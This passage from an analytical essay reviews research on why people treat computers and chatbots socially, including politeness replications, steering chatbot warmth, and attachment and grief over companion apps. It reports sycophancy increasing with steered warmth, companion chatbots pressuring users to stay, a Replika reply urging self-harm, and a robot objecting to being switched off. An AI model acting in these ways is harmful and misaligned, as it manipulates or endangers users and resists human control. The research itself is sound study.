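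This argument depends on a narrow definition of anthropomorphism. In an earlier talk, *Computers Are Social Actors* (1992), Nass himself summed up this line of research as showing that "computer-sophisticated individuals exhibit anthropomorphism". Kim and Sundar, in *Anthropomorphism of computers* (2012), asked whether people might also anthropomorphise mindlessly. If they do, a participant could react for a moment as though the computer had feelings and honestly say a minute later that it had none, so an interview after the experiment cannot rule out mindless anthropomorphism. Researchers have tried to test the mindful and mindless versions against each other, but the University of Florida's *The Psychological Mechanisms Behind Users’ Social Response to Emerging Technologies* describes the earlier findings as mixed.

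### Rival explanations

Participants might have been polite to the programmer rather than to the computer. When Reeves and Nass asked, no participant said they had considered the programmer. Participants who had used two computers also assumed that one person had programmed both. If they had wanted to spare that person's feelings, they should have been just as polite on the second computer, but they were not.

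The point about the two computers is strong. The participants' own reports count for much less, because Reeves and Nass argue throughout the book that people do not know why they respond socially to media. People who cannot tell that they were being polite may also not know who their politeness was for.

In 2007, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed three factors to explain why people anthropomorphise some things and not others, and why some people do it more than others. Unlike Nass and Moon, they did not require anthropomorphism to be a considered belief. The first factor is whether knowledge about people comes readily to mind and seems to fit the thing. The second is the wish to understand one's surroundings and deal with them well. For example, a man whose laptop keeps crashing before deadlines may say that it hates him, because a motive makes the crashes seem less random. The third is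 a lack of connection to other people, which can lead someone to look for company elsewhere.

Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo (2010) point out in *Social Cognition Unbound* that anthropomorphism, or seeing something as human-like, affects whether people hold it responsible for its actions, believe it deserves moral concern, and think it can exert social influence.

Reeves and Nass claimed that social responses occur in every group they had tested, from children to technology experts. The three-factor theory predicts large differences between people, and between situations for the same person. A widower who talks to a chatbot late at night should think of it as more human than an accountant who uses it to check a spreadsheet. The theory explains the politeness experiments less well, because people in them seemed to follow a social rule without attributing anything human to the computer. The two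 accounts may therefore apply to different users, or to the same user at different times.

Gambino and colleagues keep the idea of mindless scripts but think people have learned new ones. In the early 1990s, people had few habits for talking to machines, so they borrowed the habits they used with one another. Since then they have had years of practice with phones, voice assistants and chatbots, and may have developed scripts that apply only to machines. Someone who types "shorter" to a chatbot, without a greeting or a "please", may be following a machine script as automatically as they would say "excuse me" to a stranger, rather than thinking about the fact that it is software.

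The proposal that people use machine scripts would explain why their responses change with experience. Gambino and colleagues cite one study in which children's social responses to robots decreased over time, and another in which people's trust in a smartphone assistant was absent at first and grew over two months. But the proposal is consistent with a social response, no social response, or a change in either direction. It can't be tested until researchers specify in advance what a machine script contains and when people will use it. Gambino and colleagues accept that identifying these scripts is the first task.

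Lombard and Xu try to combine mindlessness and anthropomorphism in one explanation, in which people's responses depend on the machine's social cues. They classify faces, eye gaze, gestures, human-sounding voices and human or animal shapes as primary cues, each of which is enough to produce a social response. Secondary cues, such as written language and movement, are weaker and do not always produce one. A lifelike robot with many primary cues should trigger mindless anthropomorphism, which people can hardly help. When the cues are few and weak, people who still respond socially should be doing so mindfully, like a driver who names a beloved car.

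The politeness experiment does not fit this scheme well. Its computer displayed only text, so participants who responded socially should have done so mindfully, yet they denied responding socially at all. Lombard and Xu do accept that some people may respond mindlessly even to weak cues. In their ranking, which predates ChatGPT, they class language as a secondary cue but say that a system's ability to respond interactively should be enough by itself to produce a social response. A fluent chatbot has both language and interactivity, so the scheme does not clearly predict whether people will respond to it mindlessly.

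### The replication record

In 2022, Heyselaar repeated the text version of the politeness experiment with the original script and materials. She recruited 132 people through Radboud University in the Netherlands. Their average age was about 23. After the lesson and test, 74 participants used the same computer to rate the tutor, and 58 used an identical computer in the next room.

Both groups gave an average rating of 5.7, and the ratings given on the same computer varied at least as much as the others. The effect size was −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.3. This is consistent with a small politeness effect, but not with one close to the original 1.6.

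The result is a particular problem for the evolutionary explanation. If people are polite to computers because of how human brains evolved, thirty years should make no difference. Heyselaar suggests that the effect depends on novelty. The original participants used computers for email and word processing, so a computer that taught them and then praised itself was new to them. She lists later experiments that found social responses to technology that was new at the time, including a talking navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot in 2016. She also lists experiments that found none, with a text chatbot in 2003 and with robots in 2021.

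The list is less convincing than it looks, because Heyselaar sorted these technologies into new and familiar after the results were known. Text chatbots were not common in 2003, and it is not obvious that people had become used to robots between 2016 and 2021.

Heyselaar also raises the possibility that participants in the next room were polite on both computers because people now expect computers to be connected, and so assumed that the first one could see their ratings. The averages are compatible with this, since both are close to the 5.6 that the original participants gave to the computer that had taught them. But Dutch participants in 2022 may instead have liked the lesson more than Stanford students did in the 1990s. The original experiment's paper questionnaire would have helped to show which explanation is right, because few people would expect a computer to see what they wrote on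 paper. Heyselaar left it out because people may answer differently on paper for reasons unrelated to politeness.

A replication with robots also failed. In *Is the Social Desirability Effect in Human–Robot Interaction overestimated?*, Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) tested the same idea with a different set-up (a conceptual replication), and their data did not support their hypotheses. The change of set-up may explain the result, so it is weaker evidence against the original finding than a failed direct replication would be, but it does count against the claim that the effect is universal.

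A follow-up to the desktop experiment, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, found no effect among adults aged 18 to 29 but found one among older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51. The paper suggests that younger people have become used to social cues from computers and no longer react to them.

People in their forties have also used computers for decades, so the amount of practice cannot be the whole explanation. What people learned first may matter. The older participants grew up when it was unusual for a computer to address its user, and some are about as old as the students in the original experiment would be now. Comparing age groups at one point in time cannot separate the effects of early experience from those of age itself. The result also concerns a fairly narrow range of ages, so it is more likely to be due to chance than a steady trend across age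 groups would be.

Other evidence suggests that inexperience with computers does not explain these social responses. Lombard and Xu cite an experiment in which people with more experience of computers responded more favourably to a computer's flattery than people with less. Cohn and colleagues did not find that the effects of "I" and a synthetic voice differed between generations.

Even if the original results had held up, they would have supported less than Reeves and Nass claimed. Dourish, who reviewed their book while working at Apple, accepted the results but doubted that they justified the conclusion. The politeness experiment compared one computer with another and had no human tutor, so it could not show that people are as polite to computers as to one another.

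People can apply some social rules to a machine without treating it fully as a person. Experiments that compare how people treat machines and humans tend to find a difference. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) found that simply labelling an interviewer as a human or a computer changed how people behaved towards it. *One size fits all?* (2026) adapted a psychological test of everyday consideration for others so that participants made their choices towards a robot. They were less considerate towards robots than people are towards humans, even after the researchers adjusted the situations to suit a robot. The paper also cites games in which players cooperated more with people than with robots.

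### What the failures mean for chatbots

Heyselaar expects people to stop treating chatbots as social actors, possibly within a generation, as her result suggests they have with desktop computers. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) cites this result but assumes that the "computers are social actors" (CASA) theory applies to chatbots, because they are still relatively new and give more advanced social cues than a desktop computer could. The study did not set out to prove this assumption.

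A chatbot's social cues are very different from those of the computer in the politeness experiment, which followed a fixed script and could not reply to what participants said in their own words. Users may find it harder to grow indifferent to a chatbot that asks a follow-up question about their mother than to a line of fixed text. But hundreds of millions of people have now used chatbots, many of them every day for years. If familiarity weakens social responses, the effect should already be visible among heavy users.

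Evidence suggests that different social responses may fade at different rates. Heyselaar cites a study in which people talked to a chatbot for three weeks and found it less likeable and less intimate with each conversation. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the appeal of warm models also faded, while sadness at parting grew. People may therefore stop being polite to a machine but remain attached to it.

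Researchers could cheaply repeat the politeness experiment with a modern chatbot. After a conversation, they would ask some users to rate the chatbot in the same chat window and others to rate it on a form unconnected to the chatbot. The result would matter to chatbot companies, which often ask users for feedback inside the product. In 1996, Reeves and Nass advised product testers not to let a computer ask people what they thought of it, because the answers would be too kind.

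### Machines that express a need

Social rules also cover how people respond to someone who needs something. Lombard and Xu describe Sherry Turkle's observations of children playing with Furby, a talking toy. The children believed that it could burp and understand language, and that it might one day "die". But young children often attribute feelings to objects, so these observations are weak evidence about adults who know they are dealing with a machine.

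In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 adults each interact with a robot and then choose whether to switch it off. The robot behaved socially, like a human, with some participants and like a machine with others. When the time came to switch it off, the robot either objected or stayed silent.

People were more likely to leave the robot on when it objected to being switched off. They liked the machine-like robot less than the sociable one, and people who liked the robot less felt less stress after deciding whether to switch it off. Yet people hesitated longest when the objection came from the machine-like robot, which surprised the researchers. An objection may be more startling from something that has behaved like a machine until then.

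If this finding holds up, a system can make people hesitate by expressing a need, even without first building a friendly relationship. But while some people may have left the robot on because they felt sorry for it, others may have been curious about what it would do next or taken its objection to mean that the experiment was not over. Leaving it on also required nothing of them, whereas staying in a conversation with a chatbot takes time.

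Reeves and Nass noticed that users who grew tired of an on-screen helper character were reluctant to replace it because they did not want to make it feel bad. They recommended that the character suggest the change, say that other people like to switch too, and reveal nothing about its own feelings. A designer who wanted users to keep the character could instead have it say how much it would miss them. Some users of companion apps reply politely even when a chatbot pressures them to stay after they say goodbye.

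### Three ways of being non-rational

Calling these responses irrational can mean at least three things. A user might falsely believe that the system has feelings. They might respond as though it had feelings without believing it does, as someone can flinch at a snake behind glass. Or they might be following a habit that usually serves them well, because speech normally comes from someone with a mind, but that misleads them when the speech comes from software.

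Suppose three people apologise to a chatbot for a blunt message. The first thinks the message hurt it. The second is sure it didn't but feels uncomfortable until they have apologised. The third apologises to everyone after a blunt message and has never thought about whether to make an exception for software. Their messages might be identical, but being convinced that the chatbot feels nothing would, on its own, change only the first person's behaviour.

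False belief is the least likely explanation of the original politeness results, since the participants were regular computer users who denied being polite. It may explain more of how people respond to chatbots, since many respondents in the surveys that Kirk and colleagues cite had felt that an AI seemed conscious, and such beliefs may shift over weeks of use. But people can feel that a system seems conscious without believing that it is. Philosophers also disagree about what would count as evidence either way, so someone who is unsure and apologises just in case is not obviously making a mistake.

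The politeness experiment is the classic evidence that people respond socially to a machine even when they don't believe it is human, but failed replications have weakened that evidence. Weizenbaum's secretary, who wanted to be alone with ELIZA, is another example, but she is only one case. The robot that objected to being switched off may be a better example, though people's choice about whether to switch it off doesn't show what they believed. Belief clearly has some influence, because people behave differently towards an interviewer when they think it is human. It is still unclear how much of the social response remains once people are sure they are dealing with a machine.

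The case for a generally useful habit rests on a comparison of costs. Reeves and Nass argue that people are built to make the cautious error and treat something as human when in doubt. If *p* is the chance that the other party is a person, *C* the cost of being rude to a person, and *c* the cost of a courtesy, then being polite is worthwhile whenever

*p* × *C* > *c*

If being rude to a person is a hundred times as bad as the effort of being polite, politeness is worthwhile whenever there is more than a 1% chance that a person is there. When users know they are talking to software, that chance is close to zero, so this calculation no longer justifies being polite. Politeness may still be worth keeping as a habit, because typing "thanks" takes a second and deciding each time whether to type it may take longer.

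Learned habits fit the replication record better than a fixed evolutionary reflex does. Habits can differ between generations, vary with culture, and weaken when they stop being useful, and social responses to desktop computers may have done all three. This evidence is indirect, because no experiment described here measured people's habits and then tracked whether they changed. A social response can also be both a habit and a response without belief, since a well-practised habit operates regardless of what a person believes.

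Thanking a chatbot takes almost no effort. A user who stays for another half hour because it says it is lonely, or keeps paying for a subscription so as not to abandon it, is following the same rule of courtesy but giving up much more time or money, which changes the calculation of whether to follow it.

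## How attachment develops over weeks of use

Talking to the same system every day for a month could change a person more than a single act of courtesy does. Kirk and colleagues' trial is one of the few experiments long enough to show how. They borrowed a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but wanting can continue after liking fades, as in a smoker who craves cigarettes but no longer enjoys them.

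### Adjusting a model's warmth

Kirk and colleagues set their model's warmth by adjusting its internal activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model passes through many layers of processing before it produces the next word. At one of these layers, the researchers added another list of numbers, the steering vector:

*a*′ = *a* + λ*v*

Here *a* is the original activations, *v* is the steering vector, and λ sets the strength and direction of the steering. For example, if the activations are (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) and the vector is (0.4, 0.2, −0.6), setting λ to 0.5 changes the activations to (2.2, −0.9, 0.2). Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. A positive λ makes the model more relationship-seeking, a negative λ makes it colder and more formal, and a λ of zero leaves its behavior unchanged.

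To find the vector, Kirk and colleagues used about 16,000 pairs of replies, each containing a warm and a cold answer to the same message. They measured how much a vector changed the probability of each reply:

*S* = log (probability of warm reply with *v* / without *v*) − log (probability of cold reply with *v* / without *v*)

If adding *v* doubled the probability of the warm reply and halved that of the cold one, *S* would be log 2 − log 0.5, or about 1.39. Training adjusted *v* to make *S* high after adding it and low after subtracting it, so one vector could push the model toward either reply.

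Simulated users then asked the steered models to change their style mid-conversation. Their relationship-seeking scores moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models given only written instructions. In a separate check with 297 people, the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, and its replies remained coherent.

Besides changing the model's manner, the vector raised its score on tests of sycophancy, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. This range is slightly wider than the one used in the main trials. Participants with warm models therefore probably also got more agreement, and the trials cannot show how much of their response was to that agreement.

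In the four-week trial, about 400 people talked to the model at each of five strengths, from −1 to +1. The researchers also randomly assigned half the participants to discuss personal matters, such as health and relationships, and the other half to discuss British policy. Separately, they gave half the participants a model that could draw on summaries of earlier conversations. A second trial used the same conditions with 1,506 other people, who had only one session and answered further questions about a month later. This second trial helps show which effects depend on repeated use.

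### What changed over the month

The table compares the two warm settings (λ of 0.5 and 1) with the two cold ones. It shows average answers from the four-week trial, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold, in points |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
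| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend and not a tool | +14.5 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| AI is actually conscious | +4.9 |

Warmth made the model more pleasant to talk to but didn't make it seem more useful. Participants in Kadambi and colleagues' study did find warm chatbots more useful than cold ones, but they were mostly university-aged and spent much less time with each version.

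At the end of the month, participants still found the warm models more engaging than the cold ones, but the warm models' lead in engagement ratings had fallen from 11 points to 4. Only about half of that fall is explained by people tiring of the warm models. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session, or roughly 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold models rose by about as much.

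Participants' sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew by an average of 1.9 points a week. It grew somewhat faster with warmer models, though the evidence for this difference was weak (*p* = 0.045). Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose both daily access and a paid task. Losing the paid task may have made some of them sadder, but people with warm and cold models lost it alike, so it can't explain the difference between the groups.

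Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that people in long relationships also become less excited and more attached. They argue that this case was different because users' feeling of being understood also declined, by 1.7 points a week overall and faster with warmer models. Averaged over the month, though, people with warm models felt more understood than people with cold ones.

Repeated sessions seem to affect people's later intentions and beliefs. A single session with a warm model had no detectable effect a month later on whether people planned to seek AI companionship or believed AI was really conscious. Four weeks of sessions affected both, although most participants still thought that AI was not conscious. Later use would be stronger evidence that people wanted AI companionship than their stated plans are, but the published results do not include what participants did after the study.

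The choice to say goodbye to the AI came closer to measuring behaviour, because it took up participants' own time. People who said goodbye had reported much more sadness about the conversations ending (65.6 points against 35.9), which suggests that the sadness ratings were meaningful. But warm models did not get more goodbyes than cold ones on average, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest model. Nearly 16% of those people felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

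What people talked about affected their reliance on the AI more than warmth did. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who discussed policy, and the gap widened over the month. Part of the gap may come from the questions used to measure reliance. One asked whether participants had used the AI's information or acted on its advice that week, and it is easier to act on advice about a difficult boss than on an argument about tax.

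Memory did not make the models more engaging, likeable or helpful, and it moved people's view of the AI from tool towards friend by only 3 points. Participants did notice it, rating models with memory 83.6 out of 100 for seeming to remember earlier conversations and models without it 33.0. Even without memory, warm models seemed more personalised than cold ones, so a friendly manner may create some of the impression that a system knows its user.

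### Moderate warmth and the direction of commercial models

Engagement ratings, attachment, friendship and the intention to seek companionship all peaked at moderate warmth (around λ = 0.5) and were lower at greater warmth (λ = 1). Kirk and colleagues compare this decline to the uncanny valley and suggest that effusive emotion and claims of lived experience exceed what people expect from a machine.

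Commercial models may be approaching the level of relationship-seeking that had the strongest effects. Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score how relationship-seeking each reply was on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 matched the steered Llama at a λ of about 0.28, more than halfway from neutral to the level with the strongest effects. Kirk and colleagues suspect that preference training is partly responsible, since it rewards replies that people like at first sight.

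One language model did all the scoring, each tested model replied only once to each prompt, and newer models have replaced those in the sample. The researchers took the prompts from a set they had built to distinguish warm replies from cold ones, so ordinary requests, such as fixing a spreadsheet formula, might show a smaller trend.

### Testing the "dependency" label

Kirk and colleagues also looked at how liking and wanting changed for each person. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable participants rated the model, and wanting by how sad participants felt when the week's conversations ended. Both rose for 45% of participants and both fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the model more but wanted it less. The remaining 23% liked it less but wanted it more, a pattern the researchers call "decoupled dependency".

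The odds of this pattern were 1.28 times as high with warm models as with cold ones. The researchers converted the odds ratio into a "number needed to harm", the number of people who must be exposed to something for one extra person to be affected:

NNH = 1 / (risk with warm models − risk with cold models)

The result was 23, meaning that if 23 people used a warm model for a month, about six would show the pattern, compared with about five if they used a cold one. The difference in risk was about 4.3 percentage points, which, together with the odds ratio, implies risks of roughly 25% with a warm model and 21% with a cold one. For people who had both a warm model and personal conversations, compared with people who had neither, the number fell to 11, a difference of about 9 points.

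The figure of 23 is only just statistically significant. Kirk and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, and got a *p*-value of 0.025. A two-sided test, which allows for a change in either direction, would have given about 0.05. The evidence is much stronger for warmth and personal conversations together (*p* = 0.002).

A bigger problem is that the classification of dependency uses only the direction of each trend, so a person whose sadness rose by one point and whose liking fell by one point is grouped with someone who became miserable without the chatbot. Each person rated their sadness only four times, and the statistical method pulls individual trends towards the average, which was upward, so someone with no clear trend could easily be classified as wanting the model more.

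The extra cases of dependence could also come mainly from fading novelty. Two people who each become slightly sadder at the end of each week could be equally attached, yet be classified differently because their enjoyment changes in different ways. Someone who is delighted with a warm model at first and gradually gets used to it counts as dependent, while someone who finds a cold model dull at first and later comes to like it counts as healthily engaged.

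Warm models had no detectable effect on emotional health (a combined measure of wellbeing, anxiety and depression) or social health (loneliness and social contact). The estimates make an effect larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation unlikely in either direction. Warm models improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.5 points more than cold ones, but this benefit shrank over the month.

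Personal conversations left people with slightly worse emotional health than policy discussions did, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with the single-session trial suggests that policy discussions helped people a little and personal ones had no effect. Kirk and colleagues therefore describe personal conversations as a possible missed opportunity rather than a direct harm. However, that comparison was not randomised, and it would be surprising if daily policy discussions improved emotional health.

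Some descriptions of these results go further than the data. Gausen (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, where several of Kirk's co-authors work, said in the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* that people "sought more AI companionship even as they were enjoying it less". But the trial measured whether they intended to seek it. The written summary published with the talk also calls the patterns "addiction-like", a phrase that does not appear in the transcript.

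### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day trial with 981 people. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, asked participants to use ChatGPT, running the GPT-4o model, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

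People used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day on average, the neutral voice for 5.6 and text for 4.4. They were randomly assigned to a version, so the versions caused these differences. Hearing an answer usually takes longer than reading it, so the extra minutes don't show that people found the voices harder to leave.

The March 2025 version of the paper reports that voice users were less lonely and less emotionally dependent than text users who spent the same time with the chatbot. This finding is weaker than it sounds because voice made people spend longer, so comparing users with equal times means comparing different kinds of people. Someone who types to a chatbot for six minutes a day is unusually keen, while someone who talks to one for that long is about average. The keen typist might have become more dependent with either version.

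Heavier users ended the month lonelier, more dependent on ChatGPT and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to chat beyond the minimum. A man whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more because of the breakup, without either change causing the other.

The two trials also had different findings on personal conversations, but they used different comparison groups. Fang and colleagues found slightly less emotional dependence among people who had personal conversations than among those who had open-ended ones, in which they could talk about anything, including their feelings. Kirk and colleagues found more reliance among people who had personal conversations than among those who discussed policy. Emotional dependence and reliance are also different outcomes, because someone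 can use a chatbot's advice without feeling any need for the chatbot.

Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial had low dependence scores on average, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. Five minutes a day with an assistant may be too little to make most people dependent, and even the trial's heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day.

### Do companions relieve loneliness?

Neither trial randomly assigned anyone to go without a chatbot for the month, so neither can show whether using one is better than not using one. Loneliness fell very slightly among Fang and colleagues' participants, but so did their contact with other people. The researchers point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

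Scientific American describes an analysis of user posts about the companion app Replika. Many posts praised the app for making people feel less alone, and some called it better than real-world friends because it listened without judging. The analysis also found dangerous replies from the app, including one that told a user they should cut themselves. Replika did not yet use the sophisticated language models of later years. Kirk and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and others titled *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*.

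A person can feel less lonely after an evening of talking to a chatbot and be just as lonely a month later. Kirk and colleagues found a similar pattern in mood, which improved after each session without a lasting improvement in wellbeing. However, they studied the general population and compared warm chatbots with cold ones. Someone with nobody else to talk to may benefit more from either kind than the average participant.

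Studies of people who already use AI companions cannot easily show whether the companions cause distress. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that posts by Replika users contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than posts by comparison groups. In interviews for the same study, 18 users of AI companions often said they had turned to one when they were lonely, grieving or going through a relationship breakdown. Their distress may therefore have led them to the app.

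Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed people over time and found that loneliness predicted later use of AI for companionship, and that such use predicted later loneliness (PsyPost, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). If both effects are real, they could reinforce each other. But the analysis was exploratory and relied on self-reports, and a third factor, such as moving to a new city, could cause both.

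### The dispute over attachment and addiction

Psychologists often mean more by "attachment" than an emotional tie. In classic attachment theory, a person wants to stay close to the attachment figure, turns to it for comfort when distressed, uses it as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated from it. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. The reviewers concluded that none of the studies showed attachment in this sense or established a distinct behavioural addiction, but they accepted that people can form personally meaningful bonds with these systems.

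By that standard, Kirk and colleagues measured only part of attachment. They asked directly about distress at separation. One of their questions about reliance was about wishing to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, which is similar to turning to it for comfort. They did not ask whether the AI gave people the confidence to try new things elsewhere.

The review's conclusion is best read as a warning about what researchers have measured, not as proof that attachment to AI never happens. The review covered a small, non-exhaustive set of studies, and any that did not measure the secure-base function could not have found it. The records of the original literature search were also lost, so the reviewers had to reconstruct and check their list of sources.

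Addiction requires more than attachment. Dolan explains that relying on a chatbot for reassurance is not a disorder in itself. Use becomes problematic when a person loses control over it, lets it crowd out the rest of life, or continues despite real harm. Kirk and colleagues could hardly have observed this, because they paid people to attend and limited the sessions to ten minutes on weekdays, which left participants little chance to lose control of their use.

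*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, found that many studies treat such use as an addiction, and some borrow criteria from gambling or gaming, although no official diagnosis of chatbot addiction exists. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, distinguish people who become absorbed in escapist role-play, in a simulated companion, or in endless questions and answers. Social cues are clearly central to a simulated companion, but people who ask endless questions might do so even if the assistant showed no warmth.

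*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) argues that intensive use should be treated as a possible behavioural addiction. It cites clinical observations in which such use may have contributed to psychiatric crises in vulnerable people, including rare cases of psychotic symptoms. The paper is a viewpoint and does not test this, and a crisis can itself lead to intensive use. But a trial of 2,000 people could miss a condition that affects one user in several thousand, and that condition could do serious damage across hundreds of millions of users.

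*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* cites a survey of 123 Replika users in which people who rated their relationship with the chatbot more highly also reported more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. The respondents came from online groups for companion chatbots, where enthusiasts are easy to find, so the survey can't show how common such symptoms are among users in general.

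### When a product changes or disappears

Distress at separation is easiest to observe when a company changes or withdraws a chatbot. Companies have done this to thousands of devoted users, which researchers could not ethically do.

In February 2023, Replika abruptly stopped its companions from doing erotic role-play, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, with GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic, contrary to the general trend towards warmer models.

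De Freitas and his colleagues analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, covering the 30 days before and after each change. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Those figures alone don't indicate attachment, because customers write negative posts about any unpopular update. It is better evidence that some users said their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else", which people rarely say about other software, such as a spreadsheet program, after a redesign.

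Among the posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also used mental health terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". These are shares of a subset of posts, not rates of depression among users, and the study had no clinical assessments. Reddit users are also more likely than others to be heavy users of the chatbots, and people with a grievance have more reason to post.

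When OpenAI removed GPT-4o, users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes research by Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University, who analysed 1,482 of the movement's posts and found that users grieved for the model much as they would for a dead friend. Because the posts came from protesters, they overstate how most users felt. Still, the protesters were numerous or loud enough for OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back as an option for a time, before scheduling its final shutdown for February 2026. ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, so people can evidently miss an AI system that isn't sold as a companion.

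Interviews can reach users who don't post online. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss*, a systematic review, includes a Norwegian study that interviewed 25 Replika users over time. Updates and technical faults damaged their trust, made the companion seem like a different one, and led to grief, and some users ended the relationship because of this. An addicted person would be expected to find leaving difficult, but a user who leaves because the companion they knew no longer exists may still have been deeply attached to it.

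*Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens users' grief and anger at Replika's change to withdrawal, while noting that it is not a diagnosable condition. Grief and anger also follow the end of a friendship, and the posts and interviews can't show whether users were reacting to withdrawal or to the loss of a relationship. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *“Death” of a Chatbot*, found that people's responses to losing a chatbot companion depended on whom they held responsible, how final the loss seemed, and how human they thought the companion was. A company could therefore affect users' distress by how it handles the ending, even if their attachment stayed the same.

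### Who is most affected

People who worry about rejection in their human relationships, a trait called attachment anxiety, may be more susceptible. In a study Dolan describes, they reported more problematic chatbot use, particularly if they tended to see AI as human-like. Similarly, in exploratory analyses by Fang and colleagues, participants with stronger tendencies to become emotionally attached were lonelier at the end of the month, and those who trusted the chatbot more were more dependent on it. But a person who worries about losing friends will probably also agree that they'd be upset to lose a chatbot, so the questionnaires may partly measure the same thing.

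*Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness* (Ciriello, Gal and Turel, 2026) surveyed 277 active users of AI companions and found that the way lonely people formed intimate relationships with them varied with attachment style and age. The survey included only people who already used a companion, so it cannot show which lonely people would start using one.

De Freitas expects the people in his Reddit data to react more strongly than average. He thinks this is partly because of their circumstances, such as having fewer friends offline, and partly because of how the apps are designed. Separating the two causes would require a trial that recruited lonely or anxious people and randomly assigned them to a warm chatbot, a cold one or none.

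The evidence is weakest for teenagers, who have the highest reported rates of companion use. Kirk and colleagues recruited only adults, and the average age of Fang and colleagues' participants was 40, so neither trial can show how a month with a warm chatbot would affect a fourteen-year-old.

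## How training and business incentives produce these cues

Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA's stock phrases himself, whereas a modern chatbot generates its sentences as it responds. Its social cues come partly from the human writing in its training data, and partly from choices by developers, the company that runs the product and users. They can also come from preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers rated higher by people, or by a model that predicts people's ratings. Some cues are therefore deliberate and others are unintended.

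### Human text, characters and instructions

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people. People call themselves "I", console one another and describe their weekends, so a model that predicts their writing well can do the same. Xiao and colleagues note that designers can build human-like cues into a system deliberately or inadvertently.

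*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) points out that people often soften hard truths or avoid contradicting someone to protect a relationship. If warm phrases tend to appear alongside agreement in human writing, making a model warmer may also make it more agreeable.

Developers then shape how the model talks, which they call character or persona training. They often use supervised fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller set of example replies in the style they want. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish this from role-play. A model with a trained character still presents itself as an AI assistant, whereas in role-play it takes on the identity of a particular person or a professional such as a therapist. They cite company documents in which OpenAI describes its models as "empathetic" and "engaging" and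 Anthropic describes a "warm relationship" with users.

A company that builds a product on someone else's model can add a persona through a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before the user's first message. A language-learning company might write, "You are Léa, a cheerful baker from Lyon. Ask the learner about their day." This gives the chatbot a name, a job, a home town and a habit of asking personal questions, without further training.

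Users can also ask for social cues. ChatGPT lets them write custom instructions, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced plans to let them choose from several default personalities. A woman who tells a chatbot to talk like her older sister has chosen the cues herself, but she may not expect to feel sad when the conversation ends.

### Preference training step by step

In preference training, a model usually writes two answers to the same question, and a person, often a paid rater, picks the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers by predicting which ones people will pick. They then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers more often.

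Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how a small bias among raters can grow during this process. Reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

probability that people choose A over B = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*))

Here *d* is A's score minus B's, and *e* is about 2.718. If the scores are equal, *d* is 0 and the probability is 50%.

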